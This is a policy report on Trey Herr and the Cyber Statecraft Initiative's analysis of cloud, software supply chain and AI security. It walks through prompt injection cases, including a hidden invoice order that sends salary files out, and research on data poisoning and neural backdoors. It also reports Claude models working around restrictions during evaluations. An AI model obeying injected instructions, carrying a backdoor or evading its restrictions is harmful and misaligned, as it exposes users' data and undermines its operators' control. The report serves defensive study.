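# Trey Herr and the Cyber Statecraft Initiative on the security of AI systems and AI infrastructure

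## Who Trey Herr is and how the argument began in cloud and software policy

Trey Herr is a scholar of cybersecurity policy. He led the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, a research program of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, DC, and is now a nonresident senior fellow there. The Initiative studies the politics of computer security, and in recent years its authors have turned to AI. They mainly argue that an AI system has the security problems of the software and cloud services it runs on, plus some new ones. If so, the people who secure AI should start with cybersecurity's existing methods and institutions.

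Much of this argument is older than the current interest in AI. Herr and others at the Initiative first made it about cloud computing and the way companies put software together.

### Career

Herr trained as a political scientist. He has a doctorate from George Washington University and a bachelor's degree in musical theatre, according to his speaker biography for the security conference Swiss Cyber Storm. As a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, he worked on cyber conflict and on how people discover flaws in software. He then joined Microsoft as a security strategist. When the Atlantic Council (2019) hired him to direct the Initiative, it said his work at Microsoft had covered cloud computing, supply chain security, data governance and vulnerability disclosure, the process by which people who find flaws report them. The Initiative's later papers on AI cover largely the same topics.

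Herr later became senior director and taught at American University while running the program. By November 2026, his Atlantic Council profile listed him as a nonresident senior fellow and former senior director.

### The terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has configured it, that an attacker can use. Programmers assemble most software from components that other people wrote, and those components contain others. The software supply chain is all of this code, together with the tools and suppliers behind it. A flaw in one widely used component can affect thousands of products.

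A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and related services over the internet. Some customers rent only computing power and set up everything else themselves, while others rent a finished service, such as email, that the provider runs for them. The industry calls the largest providers hyperscale providers. In 2020 Herr counted Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Alibaba among them.

The AI models behind products like ChatGPT are very large neural networks. Hamin, Lin and Herr explain in *AI in cyber and software security* (2024) that a model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts little by little to reduce the model's prediction error. An AI system is the model together with the software, data and tools connected to it.

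An AI assistant that answers employees' questions about company files may use a model from one firm and search software from another to fetch the files. A login service controls whose files the assistant can open, and everything runs on rented servers. A thief could try to get the files by hiding instructions in a document the model will read, a new kind of attack called prompt injection, or could bypass the model by stealing someone's password.

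### Cloud computing as a supply chain risk

In *Four Myths About the Cloud*, Herr (2020) set out to correct the belief that only technical factors determine how companies build and deliver cloud services. The four myths are that all data is alike, that the cloud is not a supply chain risk, that only authoritarian states distort the cloud market, and that providers have no influence on the shape of the internet. The second myth is the most directly relevant to AI.

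Cloud computing is economical because unrelated customers share machines. A supervising program, the hypervisor, divides one computer's processor time, memory and storage among several customers and keeps each from seeing the others. A flaw in the hypervisor may let an attacker who rents one portion break into another customer's portion or the provider's underlying operating system. Researchers disclosed one such flaw, Venom, in 2015. In the web edition of the Atlantic Council's *Four myths about the cloud*, Herr added that a vulnerability broker had offered up to $500,000 for ways to escape a hypervisor.

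Herr thought that cloud providers faced some of the same flaws as everyone else, but on a larger scale. A bad chip or a vulnerable piece of open-source code is a problem in a bank's own data center too. But a company that runs its own data centers might buy hundreds or thousands of servers a year, while a large cloud provider buys hundreds of thousands and ships them around the world. One provider's decision about which supplier to trust therefore affects millions of users, most of whom had no say in it. The hyperscale providers audit the products they buy, set security standards for vendors, and sometimes design a part themselves when they cannot establish enough trust in a supplier. Herr complained that many providers let customers see less of this core risk management than of other areas of security.

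Concentration also has a security benefit, which Herr discussed. Many attackers now try a few common passwords on a large number of accounts, instead of many passwords on one account. Each company under attack may notice only a couple of failed logins. A provider that hosts all of those companies can combine the failed logins and identify a single attacker.

This is partly why Herr objected to data localization laws, which require companies to keep data inside a country. He divided the data in a cloud into what customers store there, what the provider learns about customers from their behavior, and what it learns about its own machines. Localization laws rarely distinguish between these. Vietnam's 2018 law appeared to cover all three, and so restricted even the information a provider would use to trace an attack across borders. Herr saw little evidence that localization made data safer, and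 thought local versions of a standard design could introduce new flaws. He also criticized four democracies, the United States, Britain, Australia and Germany, for demanding private clouds for some uses, which weakens the shared model that pays for cloud services.

AI is a minor topic in the paper. Herr urged the White House not to forget about machine learning, and proposed that a chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission lead a group to settle the legal status of machine learning models, their outputs and the associated data. The proposal concerned ownership and data law more than protecting models from attack.

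### The neglected layer underneath

Three years later Tianjiu Zuo, Justin Sherman, Maia Hamin and Stewart Scott, also at the Initiative, developed the supply chain argument into a criticism of how the US government oversees the cloud. *Critical infrastructure and the cloud* (2023), which Herr did not co-write, covers healthcare, transportation and logistics, energy, defense and financial services. For each sector, it examines what data had moved to the cloud, whether the sector now relied on computing at a scale only the cloud could supply, and whether it could keep working if the cloud failed.

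They identified two features that distinguish cloud risk from the risk of many organizations each running their own computers. The first, "compounded dependence", means that a huge range of organizations rely on a few shared systems, some of them obscure, so one failure can set off others. The second, "delegated control and visibility", means that customers hand over the running of their systems and lose sight of how those systems might fail.

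Sunburst, an espionage campaign that came to light in 2020, was their main example of an attack. Russian groups gained access to the identity service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. This service checks who users are and what they may open, and many organizations had connected it to other important applications, including Office 365 and Salesforce. The intruders used it to move between Office 365 accounts and read confidential documents, emails and calendars. Several US government agencies were among the victims. The intruders also used other routes, so Sunburst was not purely a failure of the cloud, but it shows how much an attacker can gain by compromising a single component that many customers share.

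A configuration error, not an attacker, caused the Google outage of June 2019. Herr had already mentioned the outage in 2020 as an embarrassing failure of a well-run operation. The error spread, Google's network became congested, and services including YouTube and Snapchat ran badly for hours. The congestion also slowed the network management tools that Google's engineers needed to repair the fault. Snapchat is not a Google product, and its users had little reason to know they depended on Google's network.

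Customers cannot always avoid this by paying for extra protection. Zuo and colleagues also describe a 2012 storm near Washington, DC, that cut power to an Amazon data center. Netflix had paid to spread its traffic over several data centers in case one failed, but it still went down because Amazon's system for rerouting traffic failed too.

Zuo and colleagues concluded from these cases that existing policy concentrates on end products and neglects the infrastructure they share. In *Policymakers must confront cloud insecurity, new report warns*, The Record's news story about the paper, Hamin said that government reviews still look at individual products and miss the infrastructure beneath them. Suppose an agency separately reviews and approves an email service, a payroll tool and a records system. If all three rely on the same identity service, the agency has a single point of failure that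 none of the reviews was designed to find.

Most of the proposed remedies concern information. Zuo and colleagues wanted the agencies responsible for each critical sector to assess how much that sector depends on the cloud, and wanted providers to disclose more about their own dependencies. They also proposed a cloud management office and a congressional task force to design an agency for protecting cloud infrastructure. They did not propose a full system of regulation because they thought too little was known to design one.

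The same lack of information limits their own case. They could establish from public sources that critical sectors use the cloud heavily, but not how likely a sector-wide failure is. The outages are good evidence for their claim that the cloud brings fewer independent failures and more shared ones. They did not claim that the cloud is more dangerous than the alternative, and they accepted that cloud systems may on average be more secure than the ones organizations run themselves, while noting that experts disagree.

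This applies to AI as well. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and Hamin and colleagues point out that this has tied AI developers to the big cloud providers, as in Amazon's and Microsoft's partnerships with leading laboratories. A developer can test a model extensively for harmful answers without learning anything about the identity service that controls access to its weights.

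### Software policy, and who wrote what

Herr's other line of work concerned the security of the software supply chain and who should be responsible for it. His profile at the DFRLab, another Atlantic Council program, lists a dataset on software supply chain security that he and five co-authors released in 2023. That year he, John Speed Meyers and Sara Ann Brackett also defended software bills of materials, which list a product's components, against opposition from trade associations. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a product's owner can use the list to check whether the product contains it. In January 2024 Hamin, Brackett and Herr, with Andy Kotz, published a study of software liability, which examined whether software makers should be legally responsible for harm caused by their insecure products.

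The 2024 brief on AI grew out of this work. Maia Hamin is its first author, followed by Jennifer Lin and Herr. It is the main text on AI security that carries Herr's name. Justin Sherman wrote the 2025 paper on protecting the data that goes into AI, and the Atlantic Council's publications list also credits Sherman with two 2026 reports on health data and AI. Sara Ann Brackett wrote the Initiative's recent papers on cloud infrastructure and supply chains.

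Herr is sometimes connected to his colleagues' papers only because he was thanked for reviewing a draft or ran the program that published them. Neither is strong evidence that he agrees with a paper, since people review drafts they disagree with and can run a program without agreeing with everything it publishes. The papers by Sherman and Brackett are best read as their own work, within a shared approach that Herr helped establish.

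### Herr's own statements on AI security

There is little public record of Herr's own views on AI security. He appears not to have set out a general position in any interview, testimony or article since the 2024 brief. An undated GovCIO Media podcast, *Supply Chain Security With Atlantic Council's Trey Herr*, treats IT and cloud supply chains as a national security issue. Herr also gave a talk titled "Broken Clouds" at a seminar in the Belfer Center's *AI Cyber Lunch* series, but Harvard did not record it.

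The closest thing to a recent statement on AI security is a few sentences in a paper about NATO, and they are far from a full account. In *Fusion on paper or in practice?*, Zuber and Herr (2026) argue that the alliance should use cloud computing to combine its members' intelligence. They expect generative AI to help with large and fast-changing bodies of data, but call it commercially immature and write that making good use of a language model inside a software system "takes time, experience, and tolerance for failure". They also warn that adversaries can manipulate the commercial and public data that such systems would draw on, and ask for data validation and human oversight. As in the 2024 brief, the model is one part of a larger system, and the rest of that system needs attention too.

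Herr's position on the cloud has hardly changed since 2020. When NATO judges whether a cloud is safe, Zuber and Herr want it to start with things a customer can check, such as who controls the encryption keys and whether outsiders can audit the system, rather than with where the servers are. On this point they approvingly quote Brackett's *Cloudbusting*, a December 2025 paper on trust in computing infrastructure, which is much better evidence that Herr shares a colleague's view than an acknowledgment would be.

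Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, supported the NATO brief, as its acknowledgments disclose. Large American providers would welcome fewer rules about location, but they may be less pleased with the brief's recommendations that NATO insist on open interfaces, standard data formats and tested arrangements for moving to a competitor.

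## The 2024 brief on AI models as parts of software systems

The brief that Hamin, Lin and Herr published in August 2024 is mostly about generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code or images. It covers only how such models help or harm computer security. Hamin and colleagues leave bioweapons, biased decisions and other dangers to specialists in those fields.

### Drivers of risk and opportunity

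For each use of AI in security, Hamin and colleagues asked what factors, which they called drivers, would make it more helpful or more harmful. For a tool that looks for flaws in code, the drivers of opportunity include how many flaws it finds that older tools miss, how well it fits into the programs developers already use, and what it costs. For a hacker using a model, the drivers of risk include the model's ability to find flaws and to carry out a long series of steps unaided.

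Some drivers raise both the benefits and the risks. A model that is good at finding unknown flaws helps programmers fix them and criminals exploit them, and the two groups may ask for help in the same words. Openness has a similar effect. Small companies and volunteer programmers can afford freely available models, and outside researchers can test them, but anyone can also remove their safeguards, and no company is in a position to watch for misuse. Trust is the hardest case. People save time with a reliable model because they check less of its work, but checking less also makes them slower to notice when it fails.

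Other drivers mainly affect one side. Hamin and colleagues see few legitimate reasons to imitate a real person without saying so, so they expect that requiring people to disclose deepfakes would burden honest users little. Teaching people to use AI safely and developing better ways to measure how far a model can be trusted should mostly help defenders. Hamin and colleagues recommend that policymakers concentrate on drivers like these. They have less to suggest about the skill of finding flaws, beyond helping defenders adopt the tools before attackers do.

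This is a sensible way to find policies that need few resources, but it offers no way to weigh one driver against another. Two readers could accept the whole list and still disagree about whether AI will make computers safer overall.

### Prompt injection, access and trust

The most important part of the brief explains how a model can endanger the system around it. The danger is greatest when the model is open to hostile input, has access to data and tools, is trusted more than its reliability justifies, and works with little supervision.

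Hostile input often takes the form of prompt injection. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents it has fetched as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow. An attacker can therefore put instructions in a web page or email that a model may read. Hamin and colleagues cite the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who found in 2023 that hidden text on a personal web page had changed GPT-4's answer to a question.

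Ordinary software has a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for data such as a name, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this with prepared statements, which keep the command separate from the data. Nobody has an equally reliable fix for language models, because instructions and documents both reach the model as text.

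The same weakness in a model can do more or less damage depending on what people have connected the model to. In the earlier example of an assistant that answers employees' questions about company files, a supplier's invoice might contain a hidden order to find the salary spreadsheet and email it to an outside address. If the assistant can open only invoices, the order fails. If it can open every file but cannot send anything, the salary data may appear in an answer to someone who should not see it. If it can also send email and nobody approves the messages, the salary data leaves the company.

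A developer who tests only the model will miss most of this. The usual remedy in computer security is to give each program only the access it needs, and that works here even if prompt injection remains unsolved.

Hamin and colleagues acknowledge that restricting what a model can do makes it less useful, and that it may save no time if a person must check everything it does. They worry that companies will therefore keep moving models into more sensitive work until one fails badly. They compare this to the "Peter Principle", the joke that organizations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. They would rather have each business decide how much error is acceptable in a particular task, measure how the model performs on that task, and compare the two. A web app, for example, offers fewer chances for serious mistakes than a library of encryption code.

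### The Stanford experiment on AI-written code

Trust can also be misplaced when there is no attacker. Hamin and colleagues' main evidence for this is an early Stanford experiment by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* The researchers randomly assigned participants, mostly students, to work with or without an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. After exclusions, 33 people had the assistant and 14 did not. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks, five of which counted in the analysis.

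On four of the five, the group with the assistant produced a smaller share of secure answers:

| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |

The results for the fifth task, in the programming language C, were mixed. Hamin and colleagues report the most striking comparison as 3 percent against 22 percent and say it concerned encryption. In the original study, the figures are 3 and 21 percent and come from the signing task. The gap on encryption was also large, but 21 percent of the people with an assistant got that task right.

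The groups were also small. On the signing task, 3 percent is one person out of 33, and 21 percent is three out of 14. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and accounted for participants' experience and security training, the effect of the assistant narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The experiment gives some reason to think that Codex made people's code less secure, but the evidence is weaker than the brief's single comparison suggests.

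The findings on confidence are more useful for the brief's argument. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant least gave the most secure answers. On the file task, trust ratings averaged 1.5 among people whose answers were secure and 4.0 among those whose answers were not. Most of the secure answers also differed a good deal from the assistant's suggestions.

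Codex is long out of date, and Hamin and colleagues already warned in 2024 that assistants had probably changed. A larger test in 2025 suggested that newer models still had the problem. Veracode, a company that sells tools for checking code, chose 80 programming tasks in which a known kind of security flaw was possible, gave them to more than 100 models, and found flaws in 45 percent of the results. Newer and larger models were much better than older ones at writing working code but no better at writing secure code. The test had no human comparison group, so it does not show that people would have done better.

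### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The case is a good test of the brief because the attackers used one of Binance's own AI tools during the attack.

*Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026) follows Binance's incident report. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software, while looking for a popular AI coding tool. Binance's security team noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer. After two interviews and a video screening, this engineer downloaded a coding test onto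 a company computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognize.

On October 20, the attackers used the AI tool and the computer they already controlled to take over the computers of two more engineers, one of whom was the target from June. That engineer's computer held a token that gave permission to deploy software on Binance's systems. On October 29, the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy their own program, reached the internal service that approves transfers, and began emptying wallets.

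Nearly all of this attack would have been possible before language models existed. It used a fake recruiter, malware, a powerful token on an engineer's laptop and a transfer service that accepted the wrong requests. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the AI tool was the only new element. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, that the attackers probably got in through a compromised laptop and a service container. In the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blamed employees' habit of letting AI write their software, but in Markovic's account an AI coding tool was the bait in June, and bad AI-written code played no part.

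The theft supports the claim that a model's connections matter more than the model alone. An internal tool had enough access to help an intruder get from one employee's computer to two others, and the rest of the attack relied on ordinary weaknesses. The theft less clearly supports the brief's account of hostile input. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods, which could mean prompt injection, or that someone with an employee's login used a tool with very broad permissions. The attackers might also have reached the other computers without the tool, since they already had a foothold and knew whom to target.

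### What the brief expected of the models

Parts of the brief were soon out of date. In mid-2024 the evidence that models could find vulnerabilities was mixed. A test by researchers at Meta had found that no language model did very well. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, got better results by giving models tools, but still thought the models needed substantial progress before they could help with its daily work.

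Progress came within months. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, the successor to that Project Zero experiment, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty version was released. In July 2025, Google said Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers were preparing to use. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The next month, Mozilla said a single Firefox release fixed 271 flaws that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found.

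Hamin and colleagues also thought that autonomous defense, such as noticing an intrusion and cutting off the affected machines, was probably beyond the generative models of the time. They mentioned the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, as a place where researchers were working on automated security. At its final in August 2025, the competing systems worked without human help to find 54 flaws that the organizers had planted, patch 43 of them, and find 18 real flaws. This is impressive, but a code repair is easier to check than a decision to shut down part of a company's live network.

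Attackers have gained as well. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of the steps in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Hamin and colleagues had listed this ability to string together the stages of an attack among the things that would make hackers much more dangerous.

This is consistent with the brief, which described the models of 2024 and set no limit on later ones. Its advice to get the tools to defenders quickly has become more urgent, but defenders need more than good tools. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the first transfers, worth almost $400 million, set off an alert. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left after the investigation had begun, and Binance said it lost time working out on the spot how to revoke access. An AI system that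 spotted the theft sooner would have helped only if someone had already decided what it was allowed to shut off.

### Unintended actions without an attacker

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, a model ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. These incidents fit the software comparison less well, because a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and no attacker was involved.

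Hamin and colleagues do partly account for such cases. They count harmful actions during well-intentioned use among the risks to AI users, and their category of "untrustworthy outputs" includes any that conflict with the operator's goals. But their explanation of why connecting models to tools is dangerous is almost entirely about attacks.

Much of their advice still works. Limiting what a model can reach and requiring a person to approve risky steps are useful whether a bad action is caused by a hidden instruction or by something the model learned in training. Anthropic responded with a limit of this kind, suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations.

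The comparison is weaker for testing and repair. A programmer can fix a SQL injection flaw by rewriting the line of code that allows it, but no single line gives a model its tendency to get around restrictions. Security testers usually ask what an outsider could make a system do. With a capable model, they also have to ask what it might do with its legitimate access, which is closer to the problem of an employee who breaks the rules to finish a job. Companies have controls for such employees, but they did not design them for a model that can try many workarounds very quickly.

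### Making AI companies pay

At the end of the brief, Hamin and colleagues suggest that policymakers make AI companies bear more of the cost of measuring how far a model can be trusted and reducing the risks of using it. They cite the history of software, whose makers have long profited from insecure products while customers bore much of the loss. The proposal is tentative and takes up only a few sentences.

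*Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (DFRLab, 2024), by Herr and three colleagues, covers the details a software liability law would need. They reviewed 123 articles published between 1967 and 2023 to see which choices such a law involves and where writers agree.

One choice is whether to hold a company liable for failing to meet a standard, such as testing its code for known flaws, or for causing harm. A regulator can punish a company for failing to meet a standard before anyone gets hurt, but a lawsuit for damages normally requires a victim. In many US states, courts also refuse to award damages for purely financial losses beyond what the contract allows, and most losses from insecure software are financial.

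Lawmakers must also divide responsibility between the maker and the customer, for example by deciding who should pay for a break-in when the company released a fix that the customer never installed. They must settle which products the law covers, who checks compliance and who may sue. There was some agreement on a few points. Nine of the articles discussed liability for volunteers who write open-source code, and none supported holding them liable.

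The answers depend on the purpose of the law. If lawmakers mainly want companies to behave better, they need clear standards. If they mainly want to compensate victims, they might choose very strict standards or none, because a company that met an easier standard might owe nothing to a customer who still suffered a loss.

AI makes it harder to divide responsibility. In the invoice example, one company trained the model, another may have built the assistant, and the employer decided that it could read salaries and send email. An attacker wrote the hidden order. Each of the three companies could blame the other two. The DFRLab study does not settle who is responsible, because it covers security flaws in software and explicitly leaves out broader liability for harm from algorithmic systems.

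*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, argues that AI's status as software does not give AI companies complete immunity from liability today. The sequel, Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, says it is quite possible that AI will end the legal protection American software makers have had for decades.

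The most serious objection to liability is that it could bankrupt a company over a single mistake. Every customer gets the same code, so a flaw that affects one affects all. An article in Lawfare warns that the economic damage from such a flaw can exceed the maker's annual revenue within hours. It gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that sent a faulty update to millions of devices. A widely used AI model poses the same problem, since thousands of products may depend on it.

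In *Standards for Software Liability*, Jim Dempsey proposes a way to reduce the danger. The law would set specific minimum rules for products and hold companies liable for breaking them. It would also give companies a safe harbor from liability if they could show they had followed a good development process, so a careful company would not be ruined by a flaw it could not reasonably have prevented.

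This is a good answer for ordinary software, though Dempsey finds that no existing framework for secure development is definite enough to serve as the standard. AI is further behind. A safe harbor needs some agreement about what a careful developer does, and in 2024 Hamin and colleagues complained mainly that nobody had good ways to measure whether a model deserved the trust people placed in it. Until such measures exist, lawmakers could more easily begin with the software around the model, for example by making a company liable if it sells an assistant that can send confidential files to strangers without anyone's approval.

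## The 2025 paper on protecting the data used to build and run AI

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) is the Initiative's most exact account of which existing security measures work for AI and which do not. Herr was one of several people who commented on drafts. Sherman defines the AI supply chain as all the organizations, people, activities, information and resources behind AI. The paper covers only the data, and a companion paper by Brackett covers computing power.

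### The seven components

Sherman divides this data into seven components. The table shows what each would be for an app that identifies birds from photos.

| Component | What it is | In the bird app |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples that shape the model | Photos labeled with the species |
| Testing data | Examples for checking the trained model | Labeled photos the model has never seen |
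| Model architecture | The layout of the calculations inside the model | The number and order of its layers |
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training | What the model has learned about telling a crow from a raven |
| Model | The architecture and weights together, as a working program | The program that takes a photo and names a bird |
| Application programming interface (API) | Software that lets other programs send data to the model and get answers back | A way for a museum to submit thousands of photos at once |
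| Software development kit (SDK) | Ready-made code that developers add to their own products | Code in the phone app that sends photos to the model |

Sherman includes APIs and SDKs, although they are not data, because so much data reaches commercial models through them. Testing data can be worth protecting because a government agency might test a company's model on examples it wrote itself. A foreign spy who intercepted those examples would learn what the agency wanted the model to do.

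### Three ways to choose protections

Sherman offers three ways to match a component to existing security measures. One starts from the state of the data, another from the likely attacker, and the third from the supplier. Sherman illustrates the second with a hypothetical American start-up that fears a Chinese military hacker will steal the weights of its image recognition model.

The start-up's weights may be stored, moving between computers, or in use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, publishes security measures for each state. For stored data, control SC-28 covers encryption, offline storage and special hardware for encryption keys. SC-08 applies when the start-up sends its weights to a rented server, and covers encrypting them in transit and protecting them before and after the transfer. PR.DS-10, from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, covers data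 in use. This is the hardest state to protect, because a computer usually has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The start-up would have to restrict accounts on that machine, isolate the model from other programs and watch for leaks.

The second method is to ask what the attacker wants and can do, where the start-up is weak, and how much harm a successful attack would do. In Sherman's example, the hacker is very good at breaking into networks and decrypting data. The start-up has strong passwords and a second login check, but its many vendors and contractors give the hacker other ways in. It has no revenue yet, so a competitor with a copy of its weights could put it out of business. Sherman suggests that the start-up divide its systems into separate parts, store false copies of the weights as decoys, and move old training and testing data offline.

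A different attacker would justify different spending. Sherman also describes a university whose health data attracts a corporate espionage firm. The firm is good at breaking into routers and phones but cannot decrypt large datasets, so the university can rely mostly on encryption and offline storage. This method requires detailed knowledge of the attacker, which Sherman expects organizations to get from cybersecurity firms, but those firms may know little about a new or secretive group.

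The third method is to check suppliers. The start-up would ask who owns each one, where it is incorporated and how it protects its systems, then write security requirements into contracts and pay for independent audits. It might also ask for an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into an AI product, modeled on the software bills of materials that Herr defended in 2023. Sherman mentions these lists only briefly and admits that the origins of many datasets are obscure. Common Crawl, a free collection that many developers use, contains more than 250 billion web pages. A bill of materials could name it as a source, but the buyer still would not know whether a few hundred of those pages were harmful.

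### Data poisoning and neural backdoors

Nearly all of these measures protect data after collection. In data poisoning, an attacker puts harmful examples into the training data, perhaps by posting them online and waiting for a developer to copy them. If the start-up downloads photos that someone has deliberately mislabeled, SC-08 helps ensure that they arrive unchanged and SC-28 keeps anyone from altering them in storage, but neither can detect that the labels were wrong from the start.

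A neural backdoor is harmful behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data or tampering with the model's architecture. Ordinary testing is likely to miss it because the testers don't know the trigger and the model otherwise behaves normally.

Sherman concludes that poisoning and backdoors need new protections, such as filters that remove harmful examples before training and better tests of the finished model. He also points to NIST guidance on cleaning datasets and on differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one example can affect a model. Buyers can ask suppliers which of these steps they take. Sherman could only outline these defenses because researchers were still working on them.

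### How little poison is enough

A month after Sherman's paper came out, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest data poisoning experiment up to that time. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison because they train on so much text.

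In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly the same thing as weights), and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text to teach each model to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They also gave some of the smaller models half or double the usual amount of clean text, and trained three models for each combination of settings.

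The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. One hundred were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training data.

The researchers chose gibberish output, a fairly harmless behavior, because it is easy to measure. They did not test whether the backdoor would persist through the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a separate test, they trained a model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior. Anthropic also doubts that the number of documents was ever an attacker's main problem. Getting chosen material into a developer's training data at all is harder, and someone who could guarantee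 the inclusion of one web page could simply make it longer.

### Newer results on defenses

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) partly answer the question about later training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built small AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer, poisoning 0.1 percent of the text used in the first stage of training and keeping all the later stages clean. The backdoor survived those later stages. For about 93 percent of test requests containing the trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. It almost never did so without the trigger, and ordinary tests of ability showed nothing wrong.

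This took many more than 250 poisoned documents. With a different trigger, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, the success rate was about 10 percent, and it fell to 1.4 percent when Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500. Larger models were easier to poison throughout, but even the largest was tiny compared with commercial models.

Because even a little poisoned data can do harm, a filter would have to catch nearly all of it. Hu and colleagues still recommend choosing training data from trusted sources, but think it more practical to control what the finished agent does. Limits on access and human approval of risky steps work here too, as does running the agent in an isolated environment. The gap that Sherman found is therefore wide when a developer collects data, but narrower when someone uses the model. Limits on access do not help,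 though, if the harm is in the answer itself, as when a poisoned model wrongly tells a doctor that a scan is normal.

A buyer can also look for a backdoor in a finished model. Microsoft's scanner, released in 2026, relies on models' tendency to memorize and repeat poisoned examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Those backdoors always produced the same output. For *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers collected 512 random outputs from a model with a different backdoor to see how readily they would reveal it, and only one was related to the backdoor.

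The broadest test so far, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. The researchers built about 800 poisoned models and looked for the triggers without using the training data. Three methods that search for a trigger mathematically never found it. A simpler method, which tries candidates from a list and ranks them by their effect, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, along with about 24,000 random words and word fragments, and a real defender could not count on the list containing it. The researchers concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

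### Whether weights should come first

Sherman's other complaint is about policy. Around 2018, many people in Washington believed data was "the new oil" and that the country with the most data would lead in AI. By 2025, Sherman writes, policymakers talked far less about training data and much more about model weights, including whether to restrict their export. Some had argued that strict privacy rules would help China win when the amount of data seemed decisive, but similar rules began to look useful once people worried about theft.

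Sherman thinks this habit leaves the other components exposed and encourages people to treat AI as separate from the cloud and telecommunications systems it runs on, so they look for new protections before putting the old ones in place. The history is good evidence that the debate moved but weaker evidence that security suffered, because Sherman does not show that companies protected their training data less well once attention turned to weights.

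The case for putting weights first is also strong. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, devoted a whole report to them, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Sherman cites. Jason Ross Arnold followed in 2025 with *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article in War on the Rocks. Someone who steals the weights gets a finished model, without needing the computing power to train one from stolen data, and the developer cannot take the weights back. The thief can run the model out of the developer's sight and remove its safeguards, as Hamin and colleagues noted of freely available models.

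Sherman accepts that theft of weights is a serious concern, and the start-up in the example spends heavily to prevent it. The disagreement is mostly about what to prioritize when money or attention is limited. Sherman does not rank the seven components, but the second method asks about the attacker and the harm a successful attack would cause, so it could produce a ranking for each organization. A leading laboratory with a dangerous model should probably protect its weights first, while a hospital that uses a freely available model has no secret weights to lose and should worry more about tampering. Even the laboratory needs to check its training data, because guarding the weights is little help if they already contain a backdoor.

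### The LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM is a free program that lets developers send requests to many different AI models through a single API. Paganini (2026), in *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*, put its downloads at more than 95 million a month. On March 24, 2026, two malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. They stayed up for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*.

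JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the attackers first released a malicious version of Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's automated build process downloaded the latest version of Trivy and ran it. The scanner stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials, which the attackers used to release their own versions of LiteLLM. OSV's public advisory *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) describes how the attackers could then collect passwords, private keys and other sensitive files from anyone who ran these versions.

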